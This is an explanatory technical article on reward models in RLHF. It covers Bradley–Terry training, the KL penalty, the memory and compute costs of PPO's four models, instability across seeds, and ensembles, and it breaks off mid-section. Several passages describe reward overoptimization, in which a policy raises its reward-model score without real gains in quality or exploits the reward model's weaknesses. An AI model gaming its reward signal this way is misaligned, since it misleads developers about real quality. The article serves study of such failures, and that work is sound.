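# The cost, instability and overfitting of separately trained reward models in RLHF

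## How RLHF uses a separately trained reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. It suits goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a summary that keeps the right details. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used it to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to text. RLHF became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised up to November 2026) places it alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions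 to math problems.

RLHF usually needs a reward model in addition to the model that people will eventually use. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Critics object that the reward model requires extra memory and computation, is unstable, and overfits the labels people provide.

### The three stages of training

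Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, so a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about executive orders and a convention on plant varieties.

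Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, trains the model to imitate good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the recipe that later work treats as standard. Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them.

The second stage produces the reward model. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and the fine-tuned model generates two answers. Answer A is "Blot the stain, cover it with salt, then rinse it in cold water." Answer B is "Red wine stains because its pigments bind to cotton fibers." A labeler picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair, and the reward model trains on many thousands of these pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and had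 labelers rank four to nine answers to each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

In the third stage, the fine-tuned language model becomes the policy, the model under training. It generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them without human input, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has learned the labeler's preference in the wine stain example, the policy should increasingly answer with instructions rather than chemistry. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the second and third stages. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and Lambert reports that later recipes involve many more steps.

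### From two scores to a probability

Labelers supply choices, while the reward model puts out scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets an item's chance of winning a comparison equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

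$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the difference $r_A - r_B$ is called the margin. Christiano and colleagues compare the arrangement to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

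Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.4 and answer B a score of 1.4. The margin is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Predicting a probability suits the data better than simply predicting a winner, because people disagree. The labelers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

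Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of the following loss over all preference pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The table gives the loss on the wine example for several margins in favor of A, first when the labeler chose A and then when the labeler chose B.

| Margin in favor of A | Predicted probability of A | Loss if the labeler chose A | Loss if the labeler chose B |
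|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the model can always lower it by widening the margin on a pair that it already orders correctly. The last column shows the loss for a confident error. If the labeler clicked the wrong button, a model that correctly favors A by 5 points incurs a large loss, and training pushes it toward the labeler's mistake. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had responded at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the choice, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry formula lets the predicted error rate fall toward zero.

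The formula also leaves the zero point of the scores open. Adding a constant $c$ to both scores gives

$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B,$$

so scores of 102.4 and 101.4 yield the same probability of 0.73, and the same loss, as 2.4 and 1.4. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers only ever compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 5 for an answer about wine stains and a score of 2 for an answer about taxes are therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. Multiplication is a different matter: doubling both scores raises the margin to 2 and the probability to 0.88.

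*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also states that two reward functions have the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, since that difference changes every policy's expected score equally. Developers usually fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' written answers averaged zero, and *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes a similar adjustment as a way to make the third stage more stable.

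### Turning a language model into a reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer takes a list of internal numbers that represents the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that has a single output. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used passed 1,280 numbers to its last layer, which computed scores for 50,257 tokens. Their new layer instead computed one score, a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers, with weights that started at random values.

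The rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining. Developers start from a language model for this reason, since scoring an answer about wine stains requires a representation of what the answer means. Training on preference pairs then adjusts the whole network, usually in a single pass over the data to limit overfitting. Developers take the score at the last token, once the network has processed the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard recipe, with the outputs at every earlier token discarded. By then, the labels often came from a carefully prompted language model as well as from people.

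Since only the last layer shrinks, a reward model is almost as large as the language model from which it started.

### Why a model stands in for the labelers

Developers could in principle drop the reward model and ask people to score the policy's answers directly. Christiano and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and their own agents learned from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Early language experiments also collected far fewer human comparisons than the policies generated answers. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for summarization and 5,000 for writing in a given style, while each policy generated two million answers during training, which would take a person about 33,000 hours to judge at one minute each. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang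 and colleagues, 2020) used about 65,000 comparisons and a million generated summaries.

InstructGPT fits this explanation less well. Each of its policies generated 256,000 answers, and its labelers, who ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, must have read between about 130,000 and 300,000. Timing matters more in that case. The policy changes after every batch of 512 answers, so the answers that need scores do not exist until training is under way. Without a reward model, people would have had to judge about 500 batches one after another while training paused. Ziegler and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they gathered labels throughout training and had to pause the run whenever the labelers fell behind. A reward model can also be used for more than one run, and Ouyang and colleagues used the same one to train policies of three different sizes.

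### Training the policy against the score

Raising the score is only half of the policy's objective. The reward model has seen answers from the fine-tuned model and close relatives of it, and its scores are less trustworthy for text of a very different kind. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference policy, and penalize the trained policy for moving away from it:

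$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the two policies' output distributions have moved apart, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. In practice the penalty comes off the score of each answer:

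$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. Suppose their policy made each of a summary's 40 tokens 1.65 times as likely as the reference policy did. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the log ratio for the whole summary is about 20. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a penalty of about 1, which cancels a one-point advantage in score. They say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

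The classic algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO uses four models at once.

| Model | Starts as | Changes during PPO | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The fine-tuned language model | Yes | The answers |
| Reference policy | A copy of the fine-tuned language model | No | The token probabilities needed for the KL penalty |
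| Reward model | A language model with a single output, trained on preference pairs | No | One score for each complete answer |
| Critic | Often a copy of the reward model | Yes | The reward to expect, given the text so far |

*HetRL* (2025) describes one round of the procedure. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reference model then computes probabilities for those answers, the reward model scores them, and the critic produces its estimates. The algorithm uses these results to update the policy and the critic.

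The critic is needed because a raw score means little by itself. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether a reward of 10 is good or bad without an expected reward to compare it with. This comparison is even more clearly needed for Bradley–Terry scores, because their zero point is arbitrary. Ignoring the KL penalty, suppose the critic predicts a reward of 1.9 on the wine prompt. Answer A scores 2.4, which is 0.5 above the prediction, so the update makes it more likely. Answer B scores 1.4, which is 0.5 below the prediction, so the update makes it less likely even though its score is also positive.

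Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both started the critic from the reward model's parameters, so training a reward model tends to mean training a second model of the same size. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) calls the reward model a less-than-perfect starting point, because a critic must give an estimate at every step, while a reward model learns to score only whole answers. In its experiments, a critic that started from the fine-tuned language model gave similar results, so the critic does not have to start from the reward model.

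The four models can differ in size. Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for the policy, reward model and critic, whereas Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model and critic of 6 billion each. Some later algorithms use fewer models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

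### Overhead, instability, overfitting and overoptimization

Overhead is the memory and computation that the reward model and any critic copied from it add to training. Instability means that training diverges, or that small changes such as a new random seed or learning rate produce a markedly different reward model or policy. Overfitting occurs when the reward model fits its training labels in ways that worsen its predictions on held-out preference pairs. Overoptimization, which is often conflated with overfitting, occurs when training keeps raising the policy's reward-model score after the true quality of its answers has stopped improving.

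Any of these problems can occur without the others. A small reward model may overfit even though it adds little overhead, and a very large one may train stably but need a lot of compute. Overoptimization can also occur without overfitting. Lambert explains that overfitting shows up as a gap in performance between two samples of the same task, while in overoptimization the score was never quite the right target. A reward model can therefore predict held-out preference pairs well and still give high scores to poor answers of a kind that no labeler saw. The policy begins to produce such answers only once training has moved it far enough from where it started.

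## What the reward model costs in memory and computation

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers pay for preference labels and train the reward model on them. During reinforcement learning, the reward model takes up memory and has to score every answer the policy samples. PPO's critic needs far more memory and computation than the reward model, because the critic trains alongside the policy while the reward model stays frozen. Complaints about the reward model's overhead tend to include the critic's as well, since the critic often starts as a copy of the reward model.

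### Labels and the training run

Preference labels take people's time. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Later developers can reuse published labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on NVIDIA language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (8B and 14B), describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. Of these, 46,000 came from two public datasets, and the researchers added pairs they had generated with language models. Dropping the reward model does not necessarily remove the expense of labeling, since DPO also trains on preference pairs.

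Training the reward model is usually quick compared with the reinforcement learning that follows. In a small experiment in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024), training a reward model on 2,000 records took about 15 minutes, while running PPO on the same number took about an hour and a half. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that training a standard reward model took 6.2 hours in its math experiments, and that training time grows with the size of the underlying language model.

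How developers group the labels also affects the amount of computation. When a labeler ranks nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so processing the pairs separately would run each answer through the reward model eight times. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the answers to a prompt together and scored each one once, which also reduced overfitting.

Training a reward model on an answer takes about three times as much computation as scoring it. One pass of training on the 130,000 to 300,000 answers that OpenAI's labelers ranked therefore took as much computation as scoring 390,000 to 900,000 answers. Each policy generated 256,000 answers. If these were about as long as the ranked ones, a rough estimate is that training the reward model took between 1.5 and 3.5 times as much computation as using it for one run, and OpenAI used it for several runs.

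Extra computation at this stage does not always produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues started their reward model from WorldPM, a 72B model already trained on 15 million preference pairs. It led early on, but one started from an ordinary 72B model caught up and finished slightly ahead, 95.2% to 94.1%, on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

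### A worked example with four 7B models

Suppose the policy, reference policy, reward model and critic each have 7 billion parameters. The figures below are illustrative and follow from simple rules about how models use memory and computation.

Each parameter being trained takes about 16 bytes of memory. Two hold the weight in 16-bit form, two hold its gradient (the direction in which training should move it), and four hold a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight. The Adam optimizer uses the other eight to store two running averages for each parameter. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models with 16-bit weights, 32-bit copies and Adam. A frozen parameter needs only the two bytes for its weight. With 7 billion parameters per model, the policy and the critic therefore take 112 GB each, while the reference policy and the reward model take 14 GB each.

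Running a token through a model with $P$ parameters takes about $2P$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on the token takes about $6P$, because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for running RLHF, counts six calls to the models in each round of PPO: one generates the answers, three process them and two update model parameters.

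| Model | Memory | Share of memory | Operations per token | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 44% | $2P$ to generate, $6P$ to train | 40% |
| Critic | 112 GB | 44% | $2P$ to estimate, $6P$ to train | 40% |
| Reference policy | 14 GB | 6% | $2P$ | 10% |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 6% | $2P$ | 10% |
| Total | 252 GB | 100% | $20P$ | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning of the same policy would need 112 GB, so PPO needs 2.25 times as much. The reward model accounts for little of the difference. Removing it would save about 6% of the memory and 10% of the computation, whereas removing the critic would save 44% of the memory and 40% of the computation. An ensemble of several reward models would multiply the reward model's memory and computation by the number of members.

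The reward model's share of the computation can be even smaller, because many developers have PPO train on each batch several times. With four passes over the batch, the total rises to $56P$ per token and the reward model's $2P$ falls below 4%. The example leaves out activations, the intermediate results a model stores during the forward pass to compute gradients afterward. Their size depends on the number and length of the answers processed at once.

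### Measured memory and the shared base model

In 2023, *Efficient RLHF* reported that PPO needs more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning. It estimated that PPO with a 7B Llama model would take 220 GB on each GPU. The GPUs in its experiments had 80 GB each.

The estimate and the worked example measure different things. The 252 GB above is a total for the whole system, while the 220 GB is for one GPU out of eight and includes about 101 GB of activations. Each GPU also held a full copy of every model's weights. The GPUs shared out only the optimizer's data, meaning the 32-bit copies and Adam's averages, in an arrangement called ZeRO-1. Those take 12 of the 16 bytes, so a trained parameter needs $2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5$ bytes on each GPU. Applying this to the four 7B models gives

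$$7 \times (5.5 + 5.5 + 2 + 2) = 105 \text{ GB}$$

per GPU, close to the 112 GB that *Efficient RLHF* attributes to the models themselves. Supervised fine-tuning comes to 38.5 GB on the same basis, which raises the ratio from 2.25 to 2.7 before counting any activations. The reward model's share also rises, from 6% to 13%, since every GPU keeps all of its weights. Full PPO did not fit on the researchers' hardware, so they measured it on a 1.3B model and scaled the result up.

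PPO could run at 7B parameters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them. For each large weight matrix, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices and trains only those. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices at the size used in these experiments have about 1 million in total. Memory use fell to 68 GB per GPU, of which 53 GB went to the models.

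LoRA increases the reward model's share of memory. Because the policy and critic no longer carry gradients and optimizer data for all their weights, the four models take up nearly equal space, about 13 GB each, and the frozen reward model accounts for roughly a quarter of the total. The policy differs from the reference policy only by its LoRA correction, and the critic differs from the reward model in the same way. Switching off these corrections recovers the reference policy and the reward model, so neither needs a separate copy. Removing these copies saved about 20% of memory with equivalent performance.

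Hydra-PPO then merged the remaining two copies. It first trains one network with two outputs, a next-token prediction and a reward score. The training loss adds the two objectives, with a weight of about 0.1 on the reward part. During PPO, this single base model acts as the policy with one LoRA correction, as the critic with another, and as the reference policy and reward model with neither. Memory for the models dropped from 53 GB to 16 GB.

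Hydra-PPO is faster because it uses the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one. Each answer still needs the same number of passes through the network, because every role has to process it. The time per answer fell from 18.75 seconds to 6.47, almost entirely because generation and scoring became faster, while updates took about as long as before.

The effect on quality depended on model size. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers calculated each method's expected win rate against the others. At 7B, Hydra-PPO averaged 55.5% and ordinary LoRA-PPO 50.7%. At 1.3B, LoRA-PPO did better, averaging 56.6% to Hydra-PPO's 52.3%. The researchers suspected that the smaller network lacked the capacity to do both jobs. When the policy and critic also shared a single LoRA correction, the 7B average fell to 46.5%, below that of plain supervised fine-tuning. Hydra-PPO also requires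 preference pairs from the first stage onward, and it saves less when the alternative is a reward model much smaller than the policy.

Developers can also save memory by running the models one at a time on the same GPUs and moving idle ones out of GPU memory, as the widely used open-source systems OpenRLHF and VeRL do. *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system that Tencent uses for features of its WeChat app, reports that swapping in a 32B model takes between 20 seconds and nearly a minute, in rounds where generation and training last tens of minutes. A frozen reward model is easy to move because it has no gradients or optimizer data. Swapping takes more time when a training method repeatedly discards answers and samples new ones, since the policy and the reward model then alternate many times in a round.

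### Where the time goes

Generating an answer takes longer than a count of operations suggests. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the policy needs 500 consecutive steps to write 500 tokens, and each step has to load the model's weights from memory. The reward model can process all 500 tokens of the finished answer in one pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this dependence between tokens as the main reason that generation dominates running time. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score loses this advantage because it also has to generate text.

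Uneven answer lengths make the problem worse, because most of the hardware sits idle while the last few long answers finish. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the median answer in a million real conversations with language models was 378 tokens long, while one answer in twenty exceeded 1,373. They measured that generation took more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF training, which left less than a third for the reward model, the critic, the reference policy and all the updates together.

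*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical figures for a 70B policy on 64 GPUs. Reward scoring takes 5 to 8 seconds, about a tenth of a step lasting 50 to 75 seconds. Generation takes 30 to 45 seconds.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the delay that a reward model causes in *OPPO*. They trained a 7B policy with a 7B reward model that had one of eight GPUs to itself. Usually, that GPU sits idle until the policy finishes its answers, and then the other seven sit idle until the scores are ready. OPPO passes each answer in pieces, as the policy generates it, to the reward model, which still gives its score at the end. This change alone cut the time to reach the same reward from 4,200 minutes to 3,500, so at least a sixth of the original run had gone to work that could have happened during generation. With a 3B policy and a 7B reward model, the time fell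 from 13,000 minutes to 10,000 (23%). The second run used different GPUs, but one would expect a larger percentage reduction when the reward model is more than twice the size of the policy.

Both figures exceed the tenth predicted in the worked example, and the delay could have been avoided while keeping the reward model. Slow answers caused an even longer delay. When Yan and colleagues instead started a few extra prompts in each round and carried unfinished answers over to the next, the 7B run took 2,700 minutes and the 3B run took 6,300.

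*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept a reward model but trained on stored answers instead of sampling new ones, weighting each answer by its score. One epoch with a 3B Qwen model took 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 54 minutes for GRPO, which samples new answers. With a 3B Llama model, the times were 37 minutes and 3 hours and 8 minutes. Some of the gap arises because GRPO trains on several answers to each prompt, but a method that runs four to five times faster while keeping the reward model suggests that the reward model is not the main use of computing time. DPO also trains on stored answers, so much of the time it saves comes from skipping generation.

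*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answers. Computing the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 training steps. The run with the 8B model still lasted more than two and a half hours, of which generation took 37% and policy training 22%. In a later stage with longer answers, generation took 81% of the time per step for the 8B model. Replacing a reward model with a program saves nearly all the scoring time, but generation and policy training still take much longer than scoring did.

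### Dropping the critic and keeping the reward model

The worked example suggests that anyone who wants to save memory should start with the critic. GRPO does without one by using the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt as the expected reward. It subtracts that average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

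Here $r_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the answer's probability. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about the wine stain and the reward model gives them 2.4, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.7. The average is 1.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the best answer gets $A = 0.8/0.63$, or about 1.3, and the worst gets about −1.4. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the scores' arbitrary zero point.

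REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead subtracts the average of the other answers' scores from each answer's score, so the best answer gets $2.4 - (1.9 + 1.4 + 0.7)/3$, or about 1.07. Yan and colleagues also list ReMax and REINFORCE++ among the algorithms that don't use a critic. All of them still need a source of reward, which in RLHF is usually the same reward model.

Some developers also drop the reference policy and the KL penalty, as Wang and colleagues did for the Nemotron-Cascade models. The table applies the worked example's rules to each arrangement.

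| Models in use (7B each) | Memory | Operations per token | Reward model's share of memory | Reward model's share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four (PPO) | 252 GB | $20P$ | 6% | 10% |
| No critic | 140 GB | $12P$ | 10% | 17% |
| No critic or reference policy | 126 GB | $10P$ | 11% | 20% |

The reward model uses the same amount of memory and computation in each row, so its share of the total grows as the total shrinks. The computational saving also depends on how many answers the policy writes. If a developer moves from PPO with one answer per prompt to GRPO with eight and keeps the same prompts, the computation for each token of a typical answer rises from $20P$ to $8 \times 12P = 96P$, and the reward model has eight times as many answers to score. The additional answers also provide more training signal, so a fair comparison would hold the total number of answers fixed. The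 memory saving does not depend on the number of answers.

### How large reward models are in practice

The worked example assumes a reward model the same size as the policy, but developers can build the reward model from a different, much smaller language model.

OpenAI trained the 1.3B, 6B and 175B InstructGPT policies with the same 6B reward model and a 6B critic. Ouyang and colleagues explained that a 175B reward model and critic would greatly increase the computation PPO required. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models."

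Under the rules of the worked example, training the 175B policy would take about 6,300 GB of memory with a reward model and critic of the same size. With the 6B versions it takes about 3,260 GB, of which the reward model accounts for 12 GB. Training the 175B policy with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. That is less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. The reward model's scoring was a very small fraction of the computation for PPO training.

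That proportion may not hold for current models. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning with automatic checks and 327 for all other training combined. The second figure is low because the project started from models that others had already pretrained, but reinforcement learning still took most of the project's own GPU-hours.

Reward models also have no standard size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) presents reward models with 1.8B and 7B parameters, while Wang and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B Nemotron-Cascade policies with a 72B reward model. The table gives estimates of the memory and computation these models require, using the same rules as before and assuming that the reward model processes all of the policy's output.

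| Policy | Reward model | Critic | Reward model's share of memory | Reward model's share of operations | Reward model and critic, share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B | 6B | 6B | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3% |
| InstructGPT 1.3B | 6B | 6B | 9% | 16% | 82% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | 72B | None | 39% | 56% | 39% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 72B | None | 53% | 69% | 53% |

The complaint that reward models are large holds for a recent example of RLHF, NVIDIA's, but not for the best-known one, OpenAI's. NVIDIA's reward model needs more memory than the entire training state of its 8B policy, even though the reward model is not trained during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reward model uses little memory compared with the 175B policy, although the same reward model and its critic take up most of the memory when the policy has 1.3B parameters.

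The reward model's share of operations for Nemotron-Cascade is an upper estimate, because these policies can reason at length before they answer and the reward model normally receives only the final answer. Suppose a policy generates 9,000 tokens of reasoning and 1,000 tokens of answer. The reward model then processes a tenth of the output, and its share of the operations falls from 56% to about 11% for the 14B policy and from 69% to about 18% for the 8B policy. The memory requirement stays the same.

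Wang and colleagues chose the 72B model after comparing four sizes from one family, which scored 92.0% (7B), 93.2% (14B), 93.6% (32B) and 95.2% (72B) on RewardBench. They also found the larger models more resilient when the policy produced unfamiliar answers. Going from 7B to 72B multiplies the computation needed for scoring by about ten and raises accuracy by about three percentage points, though that gain removes some 40% of the errors. They caution that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score does not necessarily produce the best policy.

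Other model families show no such gain. *RM-R1* (2025) points out that some InternLM2 and Skywork reward models with 7B or 8B parameters outperform versions with 20B or 27B. Differences in training data or method may explain this, but a developer still cannot count on a larger reward model being more accurate.

A small reward model may also limit how long a large policy can usefully train. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of four sizes against one fixed reward model that reasons in text before judging. The 8B policy reached the highest quality, as measured by a separate reference model, but peaked at around step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training. With a reward model that judged without reasoning, larger policies did better. The experiment does not show why the 8B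 policy declined first, but a more capable policy may find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. If so, a developer who saves money on the reward model may have to stop training earlier.

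## Unstable training and disagreement between reward models

OpenAI gave its 175B policy a 6B reward model partly to save computation and partly because its 175B reward models trained less stably. Critics also use "unstable" for two other problems, and a developer can have any one of the three without the others. First, reward models trained on the same preference pairs can score answers differently because their random seeds differed (a seed is the number that determines every random choice in a training run). Second, policy training that relies on a reward model can fail, and the cause may be either the reward model or the reinforcement learning algorithm.

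### Training very large reward models

In a short appendix passage, Ouyang and colleagues reported that training was erratic at 175B, which made the large reward models poor starting points for the critic. Their 6B reward models trained well across a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. Changing the rate by up to 50% or starting from GPT-3 rather than the fine-tuned model made little difference. Only the number of epochs mattered much, because training for more epochs led to overfitting.

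Ouyang and colleagues do not specify whether the 175B reward model's loss jumped, diverged or merely varied from run to run, or how many runs they did. The cause may have been the training settings rather than the model's size. For supervised fine-tuning, they used a learning rate of about 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the 1.3B and 6B models but 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the 175B model, so very large models may need lower learning rates. They also stored weights in a 16-bit format that covers a narrow range of numbers, and many later projects use one with a wider range.

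Later developers have trained useful large reward models. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7B to 72B parameters for Nemotron-Cascade in 2025, and the largest was the most accurate. But a good final model is only indirect evidence that training was stable, and 72B is well short of 175B.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence for smaller models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced OpenAI's summarization work with models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. They used the same learning rate for every stage and size, without tuning it, and repeated the training with four seeds. The reward models' losses looked stable, and their accuracy on held-out pairs hardly varied across seeds. The 6.9B models averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

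### Equal accuracy, different choices

Reward models with nearly identical accuracy can still choose different answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*, using T5 language models with 220M, 770M and 3B parameters. At each size, they pretrained five models from scratch that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model on the same preference data with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

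Two of the tasks used human preferences. In TL;DR, a model summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply. The researchers had a policy generate 16 answers to each prompt and checked how often two reward models gave the same answer the highest score. If they chose at random, they would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task and reward model size | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Same top answer, shared pretraining seed | Same top answer, different pretraining seeds |
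|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, although their accuracies differed by at most about one percentage point. Agreement between models that shared a pretraining seed fell as model size increased.

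Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that several models fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. Suppose that labelers have compared many short answers about wine stains but none that lists twelve cleaning methods. One reward model may have learned to reward the number of usable steps, and another to reward getting to the point. Both would predict the labelers' choices on short answers, since good short answers have both qualities. They would score the twelve-method answer differently, and since no label in the training data shows which score is right, the random seed determines which model training produces.

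Some of the disagreement in the table may hardly matter, because two of the 16 answers may be almost equally good. But reward models with different pretraining seeds also disagreed when choosing between only two answers, picking the same one 78% to 81% of the time. Models can disagree this often and still be equally accurate, because two models that are each right on 70% of pairs can be wrong on different pairs.

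Scores give a better idea of how much the disagreement matters. When a 3B reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points higher than an average one. The improvement was 1.96 points when measured by other reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a separately pretrained model did the scoring. Choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers that the scorer happens to overrate, and a second scorer with different errors does not overrate them as much.

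Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during training and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when a small KL penalty let the policy move far from its starting point.

Differences in raw scores can exaggerate the disagreement between reward models, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Across Huang and colleagues' four seeds, the average score from the 2.8B reward models had a standard deviation of 2.39 points. The spread of scores within each model varied much less, averaging 1.36 points with a standard deviation of 0.21 across seeds.

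Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models based on the 2B version of Gemma with the same data and settings. Their scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. The gaps between scores for competing answers varied too, so the models differed by more than a constant added to every score.

### Scoring with several reward models

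If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores. Such a group is called an ensemble. The simplest method is to take the mean of the $k$ scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

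$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

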